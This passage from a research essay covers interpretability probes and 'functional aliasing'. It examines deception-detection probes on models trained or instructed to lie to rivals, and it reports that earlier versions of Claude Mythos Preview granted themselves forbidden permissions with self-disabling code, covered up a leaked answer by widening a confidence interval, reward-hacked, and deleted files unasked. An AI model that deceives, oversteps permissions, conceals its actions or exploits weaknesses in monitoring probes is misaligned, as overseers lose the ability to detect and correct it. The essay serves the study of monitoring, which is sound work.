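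Reversing the sign of the ally-fitted probe would also have given a good score on rival rounds, but mixed fitting found a different direction. The cosine between the two probes at the final layer was about 0.53, an angle of roughly 58°, whereas a sign reversal would give a cosine of −1. The mixed-fitted probe also can't be combining only the prescribed answer and the speaker's identity, because the flag is the exclusive-or of those two, which no linear probe can compute from them.

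A state with two coordinates shows how the ally-fitted probe could go wrong. The first coordinate is +1 if the flag is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and the second encodes the answer in the same way. The ally states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the rival states are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) both classify every ally state correctly. On rival states, the first set of weights gives a truth AUROC of 1 and the second set gives 0.

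If the answer coordinate varied between −3 and 3 instead, standard training would give it more weight, and the probe would follow the answer. Something similar may happen in the later layers of a real model as it computes its output. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-fitted probe read the truth well in earlier layers, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. The experiments do not establish why the score fell.

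Mixed fitting also used 700 examples instead of roughly 350. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers of examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. Mixed fitting needed correctly labelled rival rounds too, and a monitor for a model that nobody has caught deceiving would have none.

### The models that did not invert

An ally-fitted probe does not always rank rival rounds backwards. The table gives the final-layer truth AUROC on held-out rival rounds for six of the models. "Instructed" means that the system prompt contained an instruction to deceive rivals.

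| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded, revised rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, original settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
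| Mistral-7B, rewarded, original settings | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, which made them appear to deceive rivals about half the time. Llama told every rival that the flag was 1, which was false in the 46.5% of rounds where the flag was 0. Mistral always answered 0. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting deception rates separately for each true value.

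These exceptions help narrow down what the ally-fitted probe measures. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth in every rival round, so a probe that measured it would have had an AUROC near 0. If the probe mostly measured the model's own answer, which never changed, that answer would add the same amount to every rival score. Any small contribution from the truth would then decide the ranking, which would fit the AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model that always gives rivals the same answer may never work out the prescribed one. In the rewarded models in the table that inverted, the prescribed and actual answers were practically identical, so their results cannot separate the two readings. In the instructed Gemma model, the two answers differed in about a fifth of rival rounds, but Jayabahu does not report which one the probe's scores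 followed.

How often a model deceives does not predict whether the probe inverts. An instructed Mistral-7B gave rivals only false answers, yet its ally-fitted probe did not invert and scored 0.970. That model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it hardly distinguished allies from rivals. The ally-fitted probe inverted, scoring 0.056 or less at the final layer, in every recorded model that answered allies truthfully at least 98% of the time and rivals falsely at least 99% of the time. The instructed Gemma model's probe also inverted, although that model deceived much less often.

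### Frozen and refitted probes

The same ambiguity can make one model look different under different prompts. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and gave each to Llama-3.1-8B without changing its weights. Each version got its own *refitted* probe, trained on that version's ally rounds. A *frozen* probe came from one reference version and was used unchanged on the other 14.

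The refitted probes' AUROCs on rival rounds ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the frozen probe's from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version of the instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival rounds, although both classified every held-out ally round correctly. Differences in behaviour do not explain the spread in the refitted probes' scores. Two versions produced false answers to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

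When an overseer retrains a probe for a new version of a model, a different result may therefore come from the retraining rather than the model. But keeping the old probe is not always better. Jayabahu applied a mixed-fitted probe from the original game, unchanged, to a version in which the model has to work out the flag for itself. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while probes trained on the new task reached 1.000. Both results are worth reporting because together they show that the information is still recoverable but the old direction no longer measures it.

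### How far the result reaches

The main experiments use a single game with one-token answers. The prompt states the flag's value, so the mixed-fitted probe may simply read a copy of the prompt that persists through the layers. To test this, Jayabahu had the model infer the flag from a comparison. For example, Queue P holds 74 items, Queue Q holds 21, and the flag is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas it could read a stated flag by layer 4. The delay is evidence against direct copying, but this model answered only 73.3% of ally rounds correctly and deceived 54.5% of rivals. Three attempts to train a reliable deceiver on the inferred flag failed.

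The results also do not show what the model uses. Steering the fully deceptive Gemma model along the mixed-fitted direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In the instructed Gemma model, steering along the ally-fitted direction at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93% in rival rounds with the flag at 1. The mixed-fitted direction, though the better measure of truth, moved it only between 37% and 52%. Even the larger effect may not come from changing what the model represents about the truth, because pushing every round the same way could just favour the answer "1". Jayabahu therefore claims only that a linear probe can recover the flag.

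Other researchers have reported deception probes with AUROCs of about 0.37 after training or prompting. Jayabahu says a score below chance is not enough to conclude that a model has lost or hidden the truth, but does not claim that perfect aliasing caused those results. The same general problem appeared in earlier work by Lennart Bürger and others, which Jayabahu cites. They found that a truth direction learned from affirmative statements failed on negated ones, and that training on both kinds separated truth from the form of the sentence.

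### When labels agree most of the time

Labels can cause trouble even when they don't agree on every example. A common way to train a deception probe is to give a model equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions and label each example by its instruction. If the model lies at rate h under honest instructions and at rate d under deceptive ones, the labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree in a share of cases equal to

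½[(1 − h) + d].

One Gemma-2-9B model never lied when told to be honest (h = 0) and lied 89% of the time when told to deceive (d = 0.89), so the instruction label and the lie label agreed 94.5% of the time. If a model always obeys, the two labels always agree, and the probe could be detecting either the instruction or the lie. Jayabahu trained such probes on four wordings of the instructions and tested them on a fifth, in rounds where the model was supposed to deceive a rival. At the final layer, the AUROC for whether the model did deceive its rival was 0.607 with one wording held out and 0.080 with another.

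Sometimes it is unclear whether a model's false statement is a lie. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many models trained to say false things cannot be shown to believe the opposite. If a lie detector does not flag such a model's false statement, the detector may have failed, or the model may not have been lying. AISI therefore built 13 test models whose hidden beliefs it could check in their written reasoning.

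### From an ambiguous probe to aliased states

When a probe is ambiguous, it is unclear what its score measures, even if there is only one state to score. Functional aliases can exist even when everyone agrees on what the probe measures, as with the coin estimate. The two-coordinate example connects these two problems.

Suppose the "truth probe" actually reads the second coordinate, which is the model's answer. It then returns −1 both when an ally asks and the flag is 0, and when a rival asks and the flag is 1. The model answers 0 in both cases, honestly in the first and falsely in the second. Now let the next message in both conversations come from an ally who asks for the flag. If the model follows the rules of the game, it answers 0 from the first state and 1 from the second. The states are functional aliases relative to this probe, and the ally's message is a separating future. Jayabahu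 did not test such follow-up messages, so the example assumes that the model would follow the rules.

A probe that reads the truth separates these two states, but it has aliases of its own. It returns 1 whenever the flag is 1, whether the model is about to give an ally a true answer or a rival a false one. To detect a lie, a monitor has to compare the truth reading with the answer. If its probe reads the answer instead, the two always agree and the monitor misses every lie. A probe for each coordinate would separate all four states.

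### The emotion readings in an audit of Claude Mythos Preview

A similar ambiguity affects a published audit. In April 2026, Anthropic released a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The card includes readings from *emotion vectors*, which are directions in the activations named after emotions such as "desperate" and "calm". *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that two hypotheses fit these readings.

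The method for finding the vectors comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main directions in which activations vary on neutral text. They acknowledge that the vectors probably still reflect some accidental features of the stories.

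Under the *functional emotions* hypothesis, the "desperate" vector measures something that works like desperation and drives the model's behaviour. Under the *situational contexts* hypothesis, the model represents the kind of situation it is in, such as how many options remain or whether anyone is watching, and the vector responds because people describe such situations in emotional language. A story about a desperate character is usually also about someone running out of options, so the label "desperate" fits both the emotion and the situation, much as one label fits both the truth and the prescribed answer in ally rounds.

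In one episode, Anthropic asked the model to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. The "desperate" reading rose as attempts failed and dropped when the model settled on a trivial special case. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then rose as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris considers these positive readings odd if the vectors track functional emotions, since the model had achieved nothing, but natural if they track the situation of presenting finished work. The argument is weak, because people also feel satisfied with wrong proofs they believe are right.

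Her other evidence concerns destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. In an earlier version of the model, steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" reduced deliberation and increased these actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did steering towards character traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Peiris argues that emotions and character traits are more likely to have the same effect if both put the model into a careful context. Anthropic suggests instead that negative emotions make the model deliberate before acting. Both explanations fit the results, and steering alone can't show which is right, because pushing along a direction that merely correlates with the situation could also change behaviour.

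Peiris also cites an experiment in which steering a model towards desperation increased reward hacking, which means finding shortcuts that earn credit without doing the task. The model's text did not sound desperate, and she concludes that desperation was probably not the cause. Later in the note, she says desperation steering changes the tone but not the behaviour, which is the opposite of what the experiment found.

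The two hypotheses overlap. Sofroniew and colleagues compared messages from a user who feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol. The "terrified" reading was higher for the dangerous dose, which they attribute to the model's assessment of the situation rather than the emotion the user expressed. Their notion of an emotion concept already includes situations that would provoke the emotion. The situational hypothesis adds that the model may represent important features of a situation in directions that all 171 vectors miss.

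In a summary of the emotion research, Anthropic suggests that strengthening representations of calm could make models less likely to write code that cheats on a task. If the vectors only correlate with the situation, strengthening them might change the tone of the output without removing the cause of the cheating. Given the results for "peaceful" and "relaxed", a change that reduces cheating might also increase destructive actions.

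### The test that Peiris proposes

The system card also describes two episodes in which earlier versions of the model covered up what they had done. In one, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using code designed to disable itself after running. In the other, it accidentally found the answer to its task and widened its confidence interval so the result would not look suspicious. Anthropic analysed these episodes using sparse autoencoder features and an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but the card gives no emotion readings for either episode.

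Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on these episodes. If the emotion readings stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the vectors miss the structure that matters for safety. Readings that rise and fall with those features would support the emotional interpretation. The permissions episode suits this test especially well because the verbalizer described excitement while the model was building the exploit, but used purely strategic language during the cover-up. Under the situational hypothesis, the emotion readings should fade between the two phases, whereas Peiris expects them to persist if the model has functional emotions.

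She also proposes comparing the directions of the concealment features with the emotion vectors. Anthropic found that the vectors closest to a feature for unsafe and risky code were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine of 0.13. Each therefore accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. However, a direction can have a small cosine with every emotion vector and still lie mostly in the space that the 171 vectors span. It would be more informative to measure the share of the feature's squared length that lies in that space, as Lee and Kondor did for their privacy probe.

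Peiris also proposes running the autoencoder on the failed tasks to see whether features for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" reading rises. If they do, or if both rise together, she would treat desperation as a by-product of the situation. Timing is weaker evidence than she suggests, since a signal that appears second can still contribute to what the model does next. Timing may also be hard to measure, because Anthropic's plots average the emotion readings over 500 or 2,000 tokens, which blurs the order of events. Reading individual tokens would avoid the averaging, but *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) finds that, although such vectors reliably pick out emotional passages, the token with the highest reading is often not where the emotion is.

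Flat readings during the cover-ups would be a good reason not to rely on emotion vectors to detect concealment. But concealment may involve no emotion, so flat readings would not establish what the vectors measure during failed tasks. Separating the two meanings requires examples in which the emotion doesn't match the situation, such as stories about calm people who have run out of options and desperate people who still have plenty. Training and testing the vectors on such stories would be the counterpart of mixed fitting.

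## States that give the same answer now and respond differently later

The coin-tossing network returns 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after twenty heads in forty. If the next four tosses are all heads, its estimate rises to 6/8 (0.75) in the first case and 25/46 (about 0.54) in the second. Researchers have tested trained networks in the same way, by adding the same text to states that give the same answer and then reading the answer again.

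### Content and weight

Li and colleagues distinguish the *content* of what they call a model's belief from its *weight*. The content is the probability that the model currently gives to heads. The weight is the number of new observations that would count as much as that probability. The two coin records have the same content, but their weights are 2 and 40.

To measure weight, Li and colleagues give a model old evidence in which a proportion π of the tosses are heads. They add m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads, read the model's new probability p, and repeat this for different proportions. They then fit

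p = c + aπ + Sκ,

where c is a constant. The slope a measures how much the old evidence still affects the answer, and S measures how much the new evidence does. The weight is

w = m·a/S.

For an ideal observer with n old tosses and no initial preference among the possible biases, a = n/(n + m + 2) and S = m/(n + m + 2), so w = n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a = 64/82 ≈ 0.78 and S = 16/82 ≈ 0.195, so the weight w is 64. A model that pulls every answer halfway towards 0.5 halves both slopes, so its weight stays the same.

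### Six routes and two readouts

Li and colleagues tested nine chat models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, all with publicly available weights. They set beliefs by six routes:

| Route | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Shown | A record of all the outcomes in order |
| Summarized | The number of heads and tails in the record |
| Told | A source's report of the probability, with the source's past accuracy |
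| Instructed | An instruction to assume a certain probability |
| Steered | A record, plus a steering vector that imitates a record with more or fewer heads |
| Transplanted | A record of 8 tosses, with activations from the end of a record of 64 copied into it |

They also measure each belief in two ways. The *continuation* is the probability the model gives to heads as the next item in the sequence. The *estimate* is the model's answer to a question. Usually the question asks how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and Li and colleagues divide the answer by 100. In some tests it asks for the probability that the next toss is heads. An ideal observer's continuation and estimate would be equal.

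The smaller models do not. In Llama-3.1-8B, the continuation follows the proportion of heads in a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The estimate from the expected-count question follows it with a slope of only 0.02. Going from a record with 25% heads to one with 75% therefore changes the continuation by about 0.37 and the estimate by 0.01, so a probe that read only this estimate would barely distinguish the two records. When the model is told the rate, the estimate follows it and the continuation hardly changes.

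### One body of evidence, two futures

The order of the tosses gives no information about the coin's bias, so a record and a summary of its counts contain the same evidence about that bias. An ideal observer would be in the same state after reading either one.

To test this directly, Li and colleagues asked the six smaller models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, for the probability of heads on the next toss. They chose records and summaries of 64 tosses for which a model gave answers within 0.02 of each other, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four models, the answer then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. In Qwen3-32B, it moved about equally far in both cases. The record and the summary are therefore functional aliases relative to the current estimate in every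 model except Qwen3-32B.

The two coin records contain different amounts of evidence, so a good observer should respond to them differently. In this pair the evidence is equal, and the models respond differently to states that an ideal observer would treat as one. An auditor who knew that both the answers and the evidence matched would reasonably but wrongly predict the same later responses.

How far an answer moves depends partly on how strongly the model responds to evidence in general. The weight cancels out this effect. The table gives the weight of 64 observations in each model under both questions. For an ideal observer, every cell would be 64.

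| Model | Record, expected count | Summary, expected count | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | not readable | not readable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
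| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The records carry the weight of 20 to 53 observations, and the summaries 9 to 151. The weights are no closer to 64 in larger models, differing from it by an average factor of 2.1 in the six smaller models and 2.5 in the three largest. The figure of 25 for Llama-3.1-8B is unreliable because it is the ratio of two very small slopes.

Under the next-toss question, Llama-3.1-8B gives the record and the summary almost the same weight, 21 and 22, but its answer moves much further after the summary. The two states are still aliases because their behaviour differs, but the difference comes from how strongly the answer responds, not from how much weight the old evidence gets relative to the new. Qwen3-32B treats the two forms alike under the next-toss question but gives the summary five times the weight of the record under the other question. Whether two states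 behave alike can therefore depend on which question the tester asks after the new evidence.

Some models also treat states alike when they should distinguish them. When the count in a summary rises from 8 to 64, the summary's weight should grow eightfold, but under the expected-count question it changes by a factor of only 0.7 to 3.5 in the three smallest models. The weight models give to a rate they are told is also erratic. Under the same question, Llama-3.1-8B does not revise such a rate after sixteen new tosses, while the other five models that Li and colleagues ran themselves treat it as worth 11 to 288 observations.

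The gap closes when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Three of the models write down the counts from the old evidence, add the new ones and calculate the answer from the total. The 64 observations then affect the answer as much as 58 to 67 observations should, whether the model receives them as a record or as a summary. If a model miscounts, it calculates its answer from the wrong total.

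Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models using only their replies. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the summary's record. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a weight close to 64, but Claude Opus 5.5 has a reasoning step that users can't switch off. Replies can't be used to determine whether a model arrives at the right weight in the answer itself or through earlier computation.

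### What happens to steered beliefs

Li and colleagues computed the steering vector from records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads and added it once, at the last few positions of a record. This shifted the continuation as much as the difference between two real records would.

In the two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses removed most of the shift produced by steering. Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12% of it and Qwen3-8B at most 24%, while the difference in predictions between real records shrank only to 42% and 43% of its original size. An ideal observer who had already seen sixteen tosses would keep 18/34, or 53%. A neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, left the steered shift in place, so the added text alone did not remove it. The steered and natural states therefore give similar predictions at first and after the library passage, and their predictions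 differ only after new tosses.

Unlike the two models that lost the shift, Qwen3.8-27B kept much of it. When Li and colleagues wrote the vector at sixteen positions, 40% of the shift remained after sixteen tosses, compared with 29% for real records. The recurrent state in most of the model's layers may preserve a change that ordinary attention would lose. But the architecture may not be the reason, because the model is also newer than the other two and is the only one of its type in the steering test. The other three models the team ran locally had no continuation suitable for this test.

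Attempts to add weight to a record, rather than content, failed. In Qwen3.8-27B, a record of 64 tosses counts as 21 observations in the continuation, and a record of 8 counts as about 2. Copying the activations at the last one or four positions of the long record into the short one left the short record's weight at about 2. Adding the average activation difference between long and short records to a short one did not increase its weight either.

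### Does the model re-read the text?

Li and colleagues propose that each time these models answer, they use attention to recover the weight of the evidence from the earlier text, rather than storing a count of it. On this account, a steered belief has little weight because the text contains no evidence for it. Written reasoning restores the weight by putting the counts in the text, where later tokens can use them.

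The best support comes from an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B processed all 64 tosses, and Li and colleagues then prevented later positions from attending to the first 48. The model had processed the last 16 tosses while it could still attend to the earlier ones, so if it had kept a running count there, most of the weight should have remained. Only 29% did, close to the 25% of tosses that were still visible.

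The layout of the text also matters, as we would expect if the models re-read it. Splitting 64 tosses under eight headings instead of one reduced the record's weight in Qwen3.8-27B from 28 observations to 9. When sixteen new tosses were added to a record on the same line instead of a new one, they had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B's continuation.

However, "re-reading" is imprecise, because attention reads stored keys and values that depend on all the preceding text, not the words themselves. Information about the amount of evidence could be spread across the activations for the whole record. If so, hiding 48 tosses would remove most of it, and copying the activations at a few positions would not transfer it. The model would then store something like a count, though not in one place. Li and colleagues describe their results on this point as behavioural and leave open how attention combines the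 evidence.

The models may instead treat recent tosses as more informative, which would be sensible if the coin might change. Suppose an observer multiplies all earlier counts by 0.96 at every new toss. With sixteen new tosses, a record of 8 would be worth about 5 observations, a record of 32 about 13 and a record of 64 about 16. This is close to the result for Llama-3.1-8B's continuation, where a record of 64 is worth 17 and the weight hardly grows beyond 32 tosses. Li and colleagues also found a strong preference for recent outcomes when they wrote 100 tosses out in sentences. But discounting older tosses can't explain why the question changes the record's weight, or why Llama-3.1-8B ignores the newest tosses when they are on the same line.

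Some of the differences may come from how the models understood the question. After a summary, several models sometimes answered with a count from the new tosses instead of an estimate. According to Li and colleagues, this lowered the answers but did not change how much they differed between few and many new heads.

The re-reading account also has to explain why the steered shift persists after the library passage, since the answer there also depends on looking back at the record. Perhaps when there are new tosses, the model attends more to them and less to the positions that contain the vector.

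Before running the larger models, the team wrote down predictions based on the smaller ones. The predictions about what sets the weight held in five of six cases, but those about the form of the dependence held in only three of eight. The general claim that weight depends on form and question is therefore well supported, at least for coin tosses, but nobody can yet predict in which direction a given model will err.

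### Choosing the future after the state has formed

Ma and colleagues introduced the method of adding the same continuations to saved states, which they call *forking*. For example, as in their semantic collisions, two short programs might both leave register X at 4, while register Y holds 1 in one and 7 in the other. A question about X gets the answer 4 from both. If the instruction "move Y into X" is then added to both programs, the right answers to the same question are 1 and 7.

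A probe might distinguish such programs by their wording. To check for this, Ma and colleagues replaced names and symbols at random, which cut the accuracy of probes that relied on surface form from about 76–88% to 25–34%.

The study's main question is whether a model keeps one compact summary of its state that many later operations use, or separate information for each operation. The researchers trained four types of encoder to compress activations and measured how many nats (units of information) each needed to describe the model's responses to later operations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single shared code needed 1.292 nats and the best alternative needed 1.508. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 1.187 and 1.481. Blocking the paths that carried the shared code removed 75% of the target effect, while blocking similar control paths removed 15%.

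The shared code is short, but it does not preserve the model's later responses well. Responses from the reconstructed states had an average divergence from the original responses of 0.341 in the Qwen model and 0.328 in the Llama model. If Ma and colleagues measured this in natural units, where complete disagreement is about 0.69, both averages are almost half the maximum. The three alternatives did about equally badly, so the comparison favours a shared code over them, but an auditor could not use the code in place of the full state.

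Ma and colleagues also applied their method to sixteen small networks whose internal organisation was known, and it classified fourteen correctly. It wrongly identified a shared code in one of the twelve networks that lacked one, an error rate of 8.3%, which was above their 5% tolerance.

Sampling many continuations from every state takes a lot of computation. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) train a second model to predict the results from the question, written reasoning and answer of a single run. One version estimates how often the original model would repeat its answer in new runs, and another estimates how the answer would change if parts of the question were missing. Two models can give the same answer in a single run even though one would repeat it nine times in ten and the other only half the time.

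To make the training data, Levy and colleagues ran the target model ten times on each question and, for the second task, ten times on each shortened version. The forecasters ranked cases more accurately than probes that read a single point in the run, such as the probability of the answer. They also outperformed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text without special training. Leaving out the reasoning made the forecasts worse, so the full run contains information about future behaviour that the answer lacks. However, a forecaster learns only about the types of future behaviour in its training data.

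### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues found a gap similar to the one in the coin experiments when they studied models of a city in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on taxi rides, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N NW E". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some noise in the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

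All three passed the usual tests. Their top predicted next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. They produced valid routes between new origins and destinations 96% to 99% of the time.

Predicting a legal next turn is weak evidence that a model has a good map, as Vafa and colleagues illustrate with a game. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that chooses a column at random and ignores the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two boards with different numbers of discs usually allow the same next moves, and only a long series of moves reveals the difference.

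The team therefore based its tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which builds on Nerode's comparison of histories. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 0.01. *Compression* tests two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Both routes should allow the same continuations, so the pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same ones after each route and 0 otherwise. *Distinction* tests routes that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true differences between the states that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are true.

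| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe for current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with 1% random detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes with 75% random detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

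The last two rows show the practical effect. At each step, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, with the stated probability. Replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% in the model trained on shortest routes. The model trained on random walks did much better, but its share fell to 51% when three quarters of its turns were replaced with the legal turns it ranked lowest.

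The random-walk model's compression failures resemble the record and summary of the coin, because two histories lead to the same state of the world but the model responds differently after each. The two shortest-route models also make the opposite error, accepting the same continuations after routes that lead to different places.

Vafa and colleagues found the same kind of failure outside navigation. GPT-4 solved all their seating puzzles when the clues determined the arrangement, but its compression precision was 0.21. This means that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted different further clues after each set. A model trained on championship games of Othello did badly on both compression and distinction, while one trained on synthetic games did well.

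They also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model had not recovered the street map.

### Later findings about the taxi models

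Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. At layer 18, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then changed the model's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether the model chose the turn that led to the destination. For 94% of the intersections, it did so in more than half of the test scenes, so the model uses the map as well as encoding it.

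According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model has a good internal map but sometimes fails to track its current position. The directions representing more than 4,500 intersections overlap in a small part of the activation space. When the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection can become more active, and the model may output a turn that is legal only there. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from the destination, which the training data almost never include. The earlier control used random errors, so it did not test for these errors, which are systematic.

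In all 146 pairs of routes inspected for the compression test, the activations after both routes identified the correct shared intersection. In 94 of these pairs, the model still rejected some continuations after one route that it had produced after the other. The states in each of these 94 pairs are functional aliases relative to a probe for the current intersection.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of the whole ride rather than to an error in the model's position at the start of the continuation. When they moved the destination further away, which made the continuations longer, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the decoded position was still almost always correct. But difficulty alone can't explain why the model treats the same continuation differently after two routes. The two states must also differ in something other than the decoded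 position, perhaps the strength of the position signal. The test is also strict, since a turn with a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other falls on either side of the threshold and counts as a failure. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds too.

Strengthening the correct position signal throughout each ride raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691 and the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. This supports the explanation, but the compression score is still well below 1. The more favourable conclusion applies only to training on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of the intersections with the same accuracy after training on shortest routes, and 17.1% after training on noisy shortest routes, so the original criticism still holds for those models.

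Longer training seems to help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained new models on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary transformer reached a compression score of 0.65 and produced valid routes in 85% of cases with 75% random detours. Also training the model to predict its next hidden state from the current one and the next token raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%.

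Teoh and colleagues prove that, if this extra training succeeds perfectly, the final hidden state contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. Their proof uses the two conditions that rule out aliases. Ordinary training enforces only the first, that the state determines the current prediction, because attention can fetch older information when needed. Two histories can therefore have the same final hidden state but lead to different futures. This agrees with the proposal that models recover the weight of evidence from earlier text.

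Other researchers have changed the test. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests whether a model's chosen move is legal after every valid sequence, which also works for worlds without a finite list of states. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests how a model responds to further training. It repeatedly trains the model on small synthetic datasets that fit a proposed theory of the world, and checks whether the model extends them as the theory would. Two weight states with equally good predictions could differ on that test.

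### A simulated nerve cell

Matching the state without matching what happens next is also possible outside language models. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described how a squid's nerve fibre produces electrical signals. Their equations contain three hidden quantities, n, m and h, which describe how far channels for sodium and potassium are open. Each lies between 0 and 1 and moves towards a level set by the voltage V. For m, the equation is

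dm/dt = (m∞(V) − m) / τ(V),

where m∞ is that level and τ is the time scale on which m approaches it.

Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, trained networks on simulated currents and voltages without giving them the hidden quantities n, m and h. After training, they fitted a map that predicts n, m and h from each network's internal state and the voltage. They scored these predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average.

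When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the map recovered m with an R² of 0.992 to 0.994, depending on the size of the internal state. Zang and colleagues then used the network to calculate how fast the recovered m was changing, and compared this with the rate given by the true equation at the same points. The R² was only 0.11 to 0.30.

The voltage alone predicts m with an R² of 0.976, so much of the high score for m could be achieved without the network's state. Adding the state removes roughly two thirds to three quarters of the remaining squared error. m's rate of change is also much harder to predict accurately when m changes quickly. An error of 0.01 in m causes an error of 0.01/τ in the rate, which is 0.002 per millisecond if τ is 5 milliseconds but 0.1 per millisecond if τ is 0.1 milliseconds. The learned dynamics introduce another error, which can add to this one or partly cancel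 it.

In the true equations, m and V completely determine how fast m changes, but in the trained networks the rest of the internal state also matters. Including it raised the R² of predictions of the recovered m's rate of change by 0.15 to 0.16. Two internal states can therefore have the same m and V while m changes at different rates, which makes them functional aliases relative to those two readings.

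To check that their method was not causing the poor scores, Zang and colleagues applied it to the real equations in two sets of coordinates. The rate scores were 0.995 and 0.970. Larger neural maps did not bring the trained networks up to these scores. But the results come from simulations with fixed settings, and another map from the internal state to m might do better.

Two further models show how an intervention can reveal the problem. Both learned explicit equations for their hidden states, but only one model's equations included the experimenter's input. On new types of experiment, they recovered the three hidden quantities about equally well (R² of 0.735 with the input and 0.740 without it). When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the model with the input predicted rates of change with an R² of 0.63, while the model without it scored −0.12, worse than always guessing the average.

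## Interventions as tests, and how they can mislead

Adding text to a saved state produces only activations that some text can produce. But an intervention can change one part of a state without changing the parts that normally change with it, so it can distinguish states or networks that no text would distinguish.

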